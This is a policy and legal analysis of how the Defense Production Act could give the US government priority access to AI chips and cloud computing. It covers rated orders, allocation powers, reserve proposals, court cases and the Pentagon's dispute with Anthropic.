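# Using the Defense Production Act to give the US government first claim on AI chips and cloud capacity

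## How a government priority order for AI chips or cloud capacity would work

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president put government orders ahead of all others and, in harder cases, decide who receives scarce goods and services. Since 2021 policy researchers have proposed using it for AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the cloud capacity built from them. They worry that in a crisis the government would need a lot of compute at short notice, and private customers would already have booked it. For example, an agency might need to search the electricity grid's software for flaws before an attacker found them. A priority order would let the agency go first at the ordinary price, instead of trying to outbid existing customers or waiting for their contracts to run out.

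*The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service history, traces the law to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War and the outbreak of war in Korea. Congress let four of the Act's original seven titles lapse in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to fix wages and prices. Of the three that remain, Title I covers priorities and allocations and would be the basis for a claim on compute. Title III lets the government buy, lend and subsidise to expand supply. Title VII contains the general provisions, including a power to demand information from companies (section 705) and a procedure for approved agreements among them (section 708). Most of the Act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

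### The two powers, and who may use them

Section 101(a) of the *Defense Production Act of 1950* contains both of the powers in Title I. Under the priority power, the president may require that work on contracts he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" "shall take priority over ...". He may also require a company to accept such a contract if he finds it capable of performing the work, so a chip supplier or cloud provider could not avoid an order by declining to bid. Employment contracts are exempt, so the government could not use this section to make an engineer take a job.

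The allocation power is wider. The president may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way, on whatever terms and as far as he thinks the national defense requires. A priority order makes the government a buyer who goes to the front of the queue. An allocation order need not involve a purchase at all, since the government is deciding how a supplier's output or capacity is to be shared out. (Section 101(b) adds a further test where that would amount to controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market.)

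Both powers depend on the phrase "national defense", which covers more than the armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) defines it to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, certain aid to foreign nations and "any directly related activity". The definition also includes emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". An agency protecting the power grid would therefore have a reasonable claim even in peacetime, but routine administrative work such as payroll would not qualify.

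Presidents have mostly left the use of these powers to their cabinets. In the White House's *Executive Order 13603* (2012), President Obama divided the section 101 powers among six secretaries. The order assigned food to Agriculture, energy to Energy, health resources to Health and Human Services, civil transport to Transportation, water to Defense, and "all other materials, services, and facilities" to Commerce. Commerce's share includes chips and servers and, on a natural reading, rented computing. President Trump has since amended the order twice. The more recent amendment, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), gave the Interior Department a share of the energy powers and did not change Commerce's share.

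None of this waits for an emergency. The law firm Covington, in *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), describes Executive Order 13603 as a standing delegation framework and not an emergency measure. What the order does demand is a piece of paper. Officials may use the powers only for a programme that one of three secretaries has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that finding for military programmes, the Secretary of Energy for energy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for everything else. (Interior now shares the energy findings.)

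There were 50 approved programmes in March 2025, according to *Defense Production Act*, a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. One existing category is defense electronics and communications equipment, so a military order for AI compute might not need a new finding. A civilian agency facing an unfamiliar kind of AI emergency probably would need one from Homeland Security. It would also need the right to put a priority rating on its order. Commerce has given that right to five agencies, and anyone else has to request it. The five are Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government.

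### What happens when a rated order arrives

Commerce's rules for using Title I are the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, or DPAS (15 C.F.R. part 700). Under DPAS a rated order is an order that carries a government priority rating, and it needs four elements:

- the rating itself, made up of a priority level and a programme symbol, such as DO-A1
- the required delivery date or dates
- the signature of an authorised official
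- a statement that the order is "certified for national defense use" and that the supplier must follow the DPAS rules

GAO explains that an agency can add a priority rating to an existing contract, as Health and Human Services did with an order for respirator masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The supplier must give the order its new priority from the day it receives the change. This may be the quickest route for cloud capacity, because an agency that already rents computing could amend its contract instead of negotiating another.

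Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations*, part of the rulebook for federal purchasing, orders rated DX go before those rated DO, and both go before unrated orders. Orders with the same rating rank equally, so a DO rating helps less when many buyers hold one. During the pandemic, health officials told GAO, more than ten companies with priority ratings were trying to buy the same meltblown fabric, a raw material for masks and ventilators. Agencies had to start meeting to deal with the effects. Many rated orders for one type of AI chip could cause the same problem.

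Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it must put any rejection and its reasons in writing. That could be too slow in a cyberattack, but the agency can set a shorter limit in the order itself for urgent emergency-preparedness needs. The parallel rules of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, allow a limit as short as six hours, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the supplier accepts an order and later finds it will be late, it must tell the customer immediately and give a new date.

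Refusal is possible only on narrow grounds. The starting rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2003), is that a supplier must accept every rated order and fill it regardless of other orders it has taken, subject to listed exceptions. A supplier that really cannot meet the date may not just say no. It must offer the next available one, as the American chipmaker SkyWater Technology notes in its *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025). Beyond that, a supplier may refuse in these cases:

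- The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for something the supplier does not normally sell or do.
- The item or service is only for the supplier's own use, and the supplier has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Filling the order would break another Commerce rule or order under the Act.

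A full order book is not one of the listed grounds for refusing a rated order. The own-use ground is especially relevant to AI because some of the largest clusters belong to companies that train their own models on them. A company that has never rented out its chips would have a fair argument for refusing a rated order. Renting out a few would weaken that argument but not defeat it. In the version of the rule that FEMA reproduces, a supplier with some sales must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. On that reading, a firm that runs 100,000 chips and has rented out at most a fifth of them would have to accept orders for up to about 20,000.

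The rating also applies down the supply chain. A company that needs parts or services to fill a rated order must buy them with rated orders of its own, normally with the customer's rating. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a manufacturer with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must put DO-A3 on its order for the system's semiconductors. Purchases below $125,000 are exempt. But defense contractors told GAO, through their trade association, that ratings had failed to reach lower-tier suppliers, partly because vendors did not know they had to pass them on.

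The government still pays for what it orders, but it pays nothing extra for priority. A supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, and it does not have to charge less or offer better terms.

Wilfully disobeying a priority order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine dates from 1950, and in November 2024 FEMA proposed that Congress raise it to $100,000. Either sum would be trivial to a large cloud company, so the prison term is presumably the stronger deterrent. Section 707 protects companies that obey from damages and penalties that result from compliance. If a provider breaks a private contract because it is filling a rated order, the customer cannot recover damages from it for that breach, and section 707 does not provide the customer with any other compensation.

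Priority ratings are routine in military buying. The Defense Department told GAO that it placed about 2.1 million ratings from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, or roughly 300,000 a year. This is a rough estimate based on the number of prime contracts, because the department rates all its procurement contracts. Over the same seven years, Homeland Security placed about 1,500 ratings, Health and Human Services 82 and Commerce 13. These totals are poor evidence of how often rated orders displace other customers, because many may displace nobody and agencies cannot see which ones do.

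### A hypothetical case: 50,000 chips, all booked

Suppose that during a shortage, a cloud provider has rented all 50,000 of its AI chips to private customers on unrated contracts. An agency sends it a DO-rated order for 10,000 chips for 90 days, which is 21.6 million chip-hours. The provider's regular business is renting out chips and the agency will pay the usual rate, so none of the grounds for refusal applies. The provider must take 10,000 chips away from existing customers by the start date.

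The provider largely decides which customers lose capacity. DPAS ranks rated orders above unrated ones but does not rank unrated orders against each other, so an unrated contract with a hospital or another government agency has no priority over one with a video-game studio. The provider would probably begin with customers on cheap, interruptible plans, then consider whose contracts are easiest to suspend.

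A month later, a DX-rated order arrives for 45,000 chips, to start at once. The remaining private customers lose all 40,000 of their chips, and the agency with the DO order must give up the other 5,000, half of what it had.

| | DX order | DO order | Private customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rated order | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| After the DO order for 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| After the DX order for 45,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

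Delivery dates matter as much as ratings, because a rated order takes precedence only to the extent needed for the supplier to deliver it on time. If the DX order had been due to start after the 90 days ended, the first agency would have kept its 10,000 chips for the whole period. If that order had been rated DO instead, it would have had no claim on the first agency's chips. The provider could have freed 40,000 chips immediately, and would have had to offer the earliest date it could manage for the full 45,000.

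The agency that lost 5,000 chips could ask Commerce for help, known under DPAS as special priorities assistance. Under Executive Order 13603, Commerce would then consult the secretaries responsible for the competing programmes, who would decide between the programmes based on operational urgency. If the secretaries could not agree, the question would go to the president.

Commerce may issue an allocation order only when rated orders cannot meet the need, or when relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to normal economic activity. It must first write a plan that covers, among other things, the quantities, the dates and the effect on the civilian market. *Allocation Actions* (2026), in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists three types of order. A set-aside would require a provider to keep, say, 10,000 chips free for rated orders it has not yet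 received. A directive could require the provider to stop one kind of work on its chips or divert them to another. An allotment would cap the number of chips that may go to a specific use.

Allocation would also spread the burden, because Commerce must distribute allocation orders equitably among suppliers and may not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Instead of taking 45,000 chips from one provider, it might require five providers of similar size to set aside 9,000 each. That would disrupt the first provider's customers much less but affect more companies. A set-aside reserves chips without buying them, and the allocation rules do not mention payment for chips that sit idle while a supplier waits for the government's order.

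### New chips and running capacity

The same rating has different effects depending on which company receives the order. An order to a chip seller such as Nvidia gives the government priority for chips the company has yet to deliver. Other buyers receive their chips later than expected, but no running work stops. The agency must then find a building, electricity, networking and staff before it can use the chips, so this route suits a need that will last for years.

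Delivery also depends on the factories. A rating does not guarantee delivery on a given date, as GAO points out. Title I compels companies in the United States, but most of the leading AI chips are made in Taiwan. Moving to the front of Nvidia's queue helps only to the extent that Nvidia has chips to deliver.

An order to a cloud provider applies to machines that are already running, so the agency could start using them within days, perhaps hours, and return them when the emergency ends. The harm to other customers is more abrupt than with an order for chips, and they cannot recover the lost computing time. For example, a company that loses access to 1,000 chips for 90 days while training a model would have to pause the run or finish it elsewhere, at a time when spare capacity is presumably hard to find.

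If a provider needs more hardware to fill a rated cloud order, it must pass the rating on to its chip supplier. The agency's cloud order would then delay other buyers of new chips as well.

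## The proposals: compelling suppliers, or agreeing on access in advance

Officials can send a rated order only once they know what they need, and by then other customers may be using the chips. Proposals for a government claim on AI compute differ on how much to arrange beforehand. Some rely on the compulsory powers of Title I, while others rely on standby agreements, which are contracts made in normal times that give the government capacity when it declares an emergency.

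### Priority in a crisis

James Baker (2021), a judge and law professor, made an early case for compulsion in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He suggested that the government might "prioritize access to cloud computing resources generally, or in times of crisis" for its own needs. He also suggested that it might do the same for general-purpose chips, because companies were turning to chips designed for particular products and national security users could run short of general-purpose ones.

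Baker would reserve the allocation power for more serious situations, such as a war or another country making an AI breakthrough that gives it a decisive security advantage. Agencies doing national security work would get the compute and pay for it. He reads the Act as letting companies insist on fair market value, though he thinks it is unclear what counts as fair in an emergency.

Baker wants Congress, the Justice Department and the industry to settle the rules in advance, mainly because disputes could delay an urgent response. If a rival country announced such a breakthrough, Washington might want to respond within weeks. But companies and universities might go to court over whether the government can claim their machines, and officials might hesitate to use a power whose limits nobody has tested.

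He also expects that the government could often get what it wants without an allocation order. In his account, the Biden administration achieved most of its COVID-19 vaccine goals by consulting companies and putting priority ratings on contracts. This approach may work less well for compute, because vaccine makers were selling to the government anyway, while a cloud company might have to turn away its best private customers.

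### Priority to build a public cloud

In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (2024), a white paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the lawyer Joel Dodge is worried about market power rather than a crisis. A few companies control the infrastructure that AI depends on, and he expects them to charge start-ups and researchers high prices. He wants a public option, a government cloud that would compete with theirs. Agencies would probably use it first, and it could later open to outside researchers. Dodge argues that a president could start on this without a new law from Congress.

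Under Dodge's plan, the government would respond to a chip shortage by using Title III to buy GPUs, the main type of AI chip, and its order would carry a Title I rating. Dodge cites the 2022 baby formula shortage as a precedent, when the Biden administration invoked Title I for a product with no obvious military use.

Dodge says the president would first have to find that the chips are scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. This may be stricter than necessary, because the Act requires those findings for controlling a material's general distribution, and a single government purchase would probably not do that.

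The money would come from the Defense Production Act Fund, to which Congress gave $588 million for fiscal year 2024. Dodge puts the price of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, at up to $30,000. At that price, the whole sum would buy 19,600 chips, with nothing left for servers, buildings or electricity. Congress must also approve Title III actions above $50 million, the price of about 1,700 chips. The president can avoid that requirement in a national emergency, or by finding that a shortfall would severely impair national defense, and Dodge notes that presidents often do.

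This would have been a modest cloud even in 2024. Dodge cites an estimate that Microsoft needed 20,000 eight-chip units, or 160,000 chips, just to add ChatGPT to its Bing search engine. By 2026, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia were planning to deploy 2 million GPUs (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). At Dodge's price, those would cost $60 billion, about a hundred times what Congress gave the fund. A priority rating would get the government's order filled sooner, but the order would still be small.

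The same partnership is to supply federal "AI factories" with 100,000 GPUs, five times as many as Dodge's plan could buy. That would not satisfy him, because the government would still depend on the big companies. A public cloud could also be useful in an emergency, since agencies could free up their own machines before claiming anyone else's.

### Priority for AI companies

Title I could also help AI companies get more compute instead of taking it from their customers. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed priority ratings for power equipment so that private data centres could open sooner. The ratings would not require an emergency. AI companies would presumably pay for the equipment, but other buyers, such as electric utilities, would wait longer for theirs.

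IFP's wider argument is that AI companies risk falling behind if they spend enough on security to keep out China's best state-backed hackers. It therefore wants the government to help with energy and permits only where companies meet security requirements. In its proposed "Special Compute Zones", companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, and the government would help finance power plants. This could increase the total supply of compute, unlike a rated order for existing cloud capacity. But the agencies would have no claim on the new chips unless they negotiated one.

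Baker had raised a related possibility, that the government could use the Act's separate powers over domestic energy supplies, in section 101(c), to get electricity to server farms.

President Trump has shown some interest in using Title I for industrial inputs. On July 30, he made findings about recoverable critical minerals in the *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), published in the Federal Register. The determination does not cover compute.

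### What the Pentagon has asked for and signed

The Trump administration has so far preferred to secure compute by agreement. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Defense Department to prioritise deals with cloud providers and other companies to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The aim is to prepare the department for "a significant conflict" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policy). The clause does not mention Title I or specify how much compute the companies should promise, at what price or in return for what.

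The agreements announced since then do not seem to give the government a right to extra compute in an emergency. In May 2026 the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, announced deals with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft had done classified work for years, and the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* reported that it was unclear whether the deals changed much for such companies. ExecutiveGov describes the companies as providing resources to run their products in classified environments. None of these accounts mentions emergency access.

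In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 90 days to write a roadmap for providing the national security agencies with adequate computing, including new high-security AI facilities. Trump's order also calls for contract terms or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend. Those terms would protect systems the military already uses but would not reserve more chips. The order does not name the Defense Production Act.

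An existing cloud contract might be the easiest place to add emergency terms. In August, Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* that the Pentagon wants to open its $9 billion cloud programme to companies beyond the four largest providers. With more suppliers under contract, it could take less capacity from each one in an emergency.

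### A reserve modelled on the airlines

Andreas Theodoropoulos (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technology and national security, has proposed a Strategic Compute Reserve. The Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centres before a war. The data centres would also be secured and certified in peacetime, so that they could switch to classified work when fighting began.

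His evidence comes from Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. In its first 38 days, American forces used an AI-based system called Maven to identify, prioritise and strike targets. The project reports that classified workloads rose 89% in a month. The daily volume of tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, rose 4,425% and peaked at 20 billion. If both token figures refer to the same peak, the military had been using about 440 million tokens a day beforehand.

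These figures show how suddenly demand can rise, but the peak was not very large. Twenty billion tokens a day is about 230,000 a second. If each chip handled only 100 tokens a second, a cautious assumption, the military would have needed roughly 2,300 chips, which one large cloud provider could supply. The case for a big reserve therefore depends on the project's forecast that a war with China would need far more compute than the Pentagon plans for. Those plans already include a request for nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure in fiscal year 2027.

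Retraining AI models could add a lot to wartime demand. An enemy might change its equipment or tactics, causing models trained on old data to make mistakes. In an op-ed quoted by CSET, Katie Caroll, a Space Force fellow at CSET, argued that access to commercial chips could allow the military to retrain a critical model in "days versus weeks". A few thousand chips might not be enough for that kind of work.

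Theodoropoulos's model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the United States created in the early 1950s so that the military could use airliners in a crisis without owning them. Airlines promise particular aircraft and crews, and in return become eligible for the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business. The aircraft carry ordinary customers until the military activates the fleet, and the government pays for the flights it uses. The military has activated the fleet for operations including the Gulf War, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan, when it called up just 18 aircraft.

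The military can activate the fleet in three stages, depending on the size of the crisis. A compute reserve could work the same way. The table shows what the hypothetical cloud provider with 50,000 chips might promise at each stage, using invented numbers.

| Stage | When the military would activate the air fleet | Chips the provider might promise, in total |
|---|---|---|
| I | A regional crisis | 2,000 |
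| II | A major war in one region | 10,000 |
| III | National mobilisation | 25,000 |

The provider would know in advance how many chips it might lose. It could rent 2,000 of them at a discount to customers who accept interruptions, so a Stage I activation would not break any contracts. It could also warn other customers that a major war might affect them. A rated order without warning would give it much less chance to prepare.

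Companies would want something in return. Peacetime government work may be enough for an airline with seats to fill, but a cloud provider whose chips are all booked might not need the business. The Pentagon might have to pay a retainer, and someone would have to pay to certify the data centres. That could be expensive if the military wanted thousands of chips ready for classified work at short notice.

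A standby agreement might still have to rely on Title I. Section 707 might not protect a provider from damages if it drops a private customer only because it promised capacity to the Pentagon. The government could address this by putting a priority rating on the standby contract. The air fleet provides some precedent, because Baker identifies the designation of its aircraft as the one apparent use of the allocation power since the Korean War.

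Both the Action Plan's clause and the Strategic Compute Reserve are for the military, so a civilian agency trying to protect the power grid would not necessarily benefit from either. An older plan, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), proposed a broader reserve for many kinds of national crisis. Its examples, quoted by OODA Loop, include hurricanes, pandemics, chemical spills and space missions in trouble. Government, universities, nonprofits and companies would supply the computing and the experts. The idea grew out of a consortium that had pooled high-performance computers during the COVID-19 pandemic, as the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NSTC releases blueprint for COVID-inspired National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) explains.

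### Letting competitors plan together

Splitting a claim for 45,000 chips among five cloud providers would not suit an agency that needs all its chips in one place. One provider could free all 45,000 while the other four took on the customers it had to drop, but the companies would have to discuss their spare capacity and divide up customers. Competitors who did that on their own could be breaking antitrust law.

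Section 708 of the Act offers a way around this. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives those companies a limited antitrust defense for actions they take under the agreements. Baker describes the process using a 2020 agreement on pandemic medical supplies. FEMA's head had to find that the agreement was necessary to help provide for the national defense. The Attorney General, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. FEMA also had to approve particular activities before the defense covered them.

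Baker thought that an AI breakthrough might call for a similar effort. The government still uses the procedure for other industries, and in April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had approved an updated agreement for a nuclear fuel consortium. The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, which rests on section 708, is a closer parallel to a compute reserve. Under it, shipping companies promise capacity to the military in three stages and get preference for its peacetime cargo.

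On June 11, 2026, Trump gave the Secretary of War authority to sponsor these agreements in the *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (Federal Register, 2026). Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, had pushed for this for nine months. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that he said the agreements would let companies work together on supply problems and "essentially collude".

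Cadenazzi was talking about munitions suppliers, and the president's findings also single out munitions. But the delegation published in the Federal Register (2026) covers agreements "to help provide for the national defense" and is not limited to weapons. The secretary could therefore try to arrange an agreement for cloud capacity without a new delegation from the president, although he would still have to meet section 708's consultation and approval requirements. The Pentagon would also need a contract or a rated order to get the chips, because an antitrust defense does not oblige any company to supply them.

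## Whether the law reaches AI chips and cloud services

An agency that used Title I to get AI compute would have a strong legal case if it only wanted priority for something a company already sells. Its case would be weaker if it forced an unwilling company into a new contract, weaker still if it took capacity from other customers, and weakest if it demanded a product the company does not make.

### Going first for a product already on sale

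Law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes this kind of priority as queue-jumping. He considers the power well established and says agencies already use it for software and IT services. A rated order for cloud capacity would extend that practice only slightly.

During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered passenger jets late to Eastern Air Lines because military work came first, and the airline sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the Act could excuse such delays, even where officials had asked for priority informally.

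A company could still argue that the government's need has nothing to do with national defense. Baker expects this legal challenge and five others. The argument would probably fail against an agency protecting the power grid, but it would have a better chance against one that wanted chips for general research.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* objects more broadly that the Congress of the 1950s almost certainly did not intend to give presidents control or licensing power over technologies like AI. But later Congresses have renewed the Act more than 50 times, by Baker's count, and extended it to critical infrastructure and critical technologies. A rated order for chips also does not involve licensing.

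### The Biden administration's reporting order

The main precedent for applying the Act to AI is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Under section 4.2, developers of the most powerful models had to report their training activities, their safety test results, and how they protected their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

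The order set initial thresholds, which Commerce could change. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly the capacity of 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision. Many clusters that could be useful in an emergency would have fallen below the threshold.

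In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule.

Biden relied on the information power in Title VII, not on Title I. Rozenshtein points out that this makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But while the information power lets the government ask a company how many chips it has, it does not allow the government to take them.

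Some critics thought even the reporting went too far. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that the Act exists to secure supplies for national defense. In her view, it lets the president collect information for that purpose but not for regulating how companies develop AI. She adds that AI is not in short supply.

This objection barely applies to an order for compute, which aims to secure a supply. Mehra herself lists protecting the supply chains for defense-related AI hardware as a lawful use of the Act. But she would want a clear link to national defense, a specific threat and a tangible need. Emergency work on the power grid would probably meet those conditions, but Dodge's public cloud might not, because his main aim is to increase competition.

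Dodge and Mehra also disagree about the 2022 baby formula orders. He cites them as a precedent, while she thinks they exceeded the Act, partly because many families could buy other brands. By the same reasoning, an agency that could rent spare chips elsewhere should not take chips that customers have already booked. But section 101(a) does not require a shortage before the government can claim priority.

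Commerce would need to know how many chips each cloud provider has before it could use the allocation power to divide a burden fairly among them. No general federal duty to report large clusters seems to have replaced Biden's, but the department could conduct a mandatory survey under section 705. According to Baker, it can ask about customers and sources of supply in these surveys, and it treats the answers as confidential. As of 2021, when he wrote, the department had last published an assessment of the American AI industry in 1994.

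A survey of compute would fit Mehra's reading of the Act better than the reports Biden required, because Commerce would use the survey to plan for defense needs. The survey would be of little use unless Commerce did it before a crisis.

### Forcing a company to accept a new contract

Baker is unsure whether the government can make a company accept a new contract. Section 101(a) gives priority to "performance under contracts or orders", and he thinks the word "under" could imply that a contract already exists. On that reading, the government could add an order to an existing cloud contract but could not force a provider to take on a new customer.

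The government reads the Act more broadly, and its reading seems stronger. The president may require "acceptance" from any person he finds capable of doing the work, wording that would be odd if it covered only companies that had already signed contracts. DPAS also requires suppliers to accept rated orders, with listed exceptions. An agency could avoid the problem by using a provider it already has a contract with.

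The harder question of whose terms apply came up in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted it available for "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's leaders on February 24 and gave them three days to agree. If they didn't, he said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

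Hegseth wanted to change the terms on which the military used Claude, not to get chips or priority over other customers. Rozenshtein thinks the government could have argued that Claude without the restrictions was the same product, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could have replied that it did not sell Claude without those restrictions to anyone. DPAS also normally lets a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Rozenshtein thinks neither side was certain to win, but he suggests that the allocation power's broad wording may favour the government.

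A similar dispute could arise over cloud capacity if a provider's terms forbid something the agency wants to do. An agency that accepts the standard terms and only wants its chips sooner would have a much easier case.

No Title I order against Anthropic seems to have followed. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) says the administration had apparently dropped the idea by February 27. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk instead. The California court ruled for Anthropic in August. In September, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider. In late November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.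 Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the court probably would. These cases concern the designation, so they are unlikely to settle what Title I allows.

### Taking capacity from other customers

Baker calls the wording of the allocation power broad, "if not breathtaking", and suspects that presidents may hesitate to use it for that reason.

The main limit is Section 101(b), which requires the president to make two findings before the government may control the "general distribution" of a material among civilian buyers. The material must be scarce and essential to defense, and the government must have no other way to meet defense needs without causing appreciable hardship to civilians. Deciding how many chips each civilian industry could have would require these findings. Taking 10,000 chips from one cloud provider for 90 days probably would not, although Dodge applies the test to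 any use of Title I.

Section 101(b) refers to "material", and rented computing is a service, so a government lawyer might argue that the section's limit does not protect cloud customers. Executive Order 13603 mostly addresses this by requiring the findings for "applicable services" as well, but a president could amend the order. The findings may not be much of an obstacle anyway, since Baker reports that both Trump and Biden made them for COVID-19 supplies.

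The larger problem is the lack of modern precedents. During the Korean War, the government used its allocation power to divide aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. Baker found almost no use of the power after that, apart from the reserve air fleet. Rozenshtein also calls the allocation power largely untested, but says that the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic.

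Rozenshtein seems to be right that the pandemic was an exception. In April 2020, FEMA allocated certain masks, respirators and gloves to domestic use, and exporters needed its approval to ship them abroad. The closest equivalent for AI would be an order to keep Nvidia's planned chip exports in the United States. Taking running machines away from American customers would be a bigger step.

The energy actions of 2026 add little evidence about that step. In March, Trump extended the Energy Department's authority to allocate contracts under Title I, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*, but his April determinations on grid equipment, coal, oil and gas used Title III. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on December 4, largely copies the Energy Department's procedures to govern Interior's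 new powers. The rule also suggests that the administration considers Title I still in force, although Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026.

The administration has used the Act more forcefully to support restarting an oil pipeline near Santa Barbara, California (Fernandez, 2026, *Trump expands federal power over energy production as Sable pipeline fight continues*). In August a federal judge let the operator keep pumping and moved oversight from state to federal officials (Velie, 2026, *Company can pump oil off Santa Barbara coast, judge rules*). Law360's *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* predicts that the ruling will not settle the dispute.

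The pipeline ruling bears on Baker's question of whether an order under the Act can override other laws. Congress usually makes such a power explicit, but it did not do so in the Act. If other courts follow the California judge, the government might be able to keep a data centre running in an emergency despite a state limit on its backup generators. But the ruling concerned state regulation and did not address customers losing something they had paid for.

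### Would the Supreme Court allow it?

Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear permission from Congress before accepting that the executive has a power of great economic or political importance. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. Endrias and Rozenshtein report that three justices saw no exception to the doctrine for emergency or national security laws. Those justices also treated the lack of historical precedent as a warning sign, which counts against the allocation power.

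The government has a good reply because the tariff case depended on whether a general word included a particular power, while Title I expressly allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities. Rozenshtein accepts that Congress clearly authorised some compulsion, but he thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority for existing products.

Mehra argued in 2025 that courts would be more lenient where the president has his own constitutional powers, such as in foreign affairs. The tariff opinion makes that argument riskier to rely on, although three justices cannot settle the matter. A temporary claim on one provider's chips would probably survive a court challenge, but a plan to ration the country's AI compute for years would be much more vulnerable.

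Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that, under the doctrine, licensing AI models would require Congress to pass a new law.

Critics of the Act also cite the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman, who had seized steel mills during the Korean War without relying on a statute. A president who issued an allocation order to a cloud provider would be using a power Congress gave him, and the provider would still own and run its data centres.

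### Could anyone claim compensation?

Baker expects some companies to bring claims under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A cloud provider would have a weak claim if it received its usual price, and a stronger one if the government made it keep chips idle without paying for them.

The customers would lose more, and two cases from the First World War suggest how courts might treat them. In one, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire production of steel plate, and a buyer, Omnia, lost the profit it had expected from its contract. The Supreme Court refused compensation in 1923 because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. In the other, the government took all the electricity a power company could produce at Niagara Falls, and International Paper lost the water it was entitled to draw for its mill.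 The Court ordered compensation in 1931 because it considered the right to the water to be property.

A company whose new chips arrive late is in much the same position as Omnia. A customer with a long lease on a particular cluster might compare itself to the paper mill. Most cloud customers would probably find that difficult, because their contracts promise a certain amount of computing rather than rights to specific machines.

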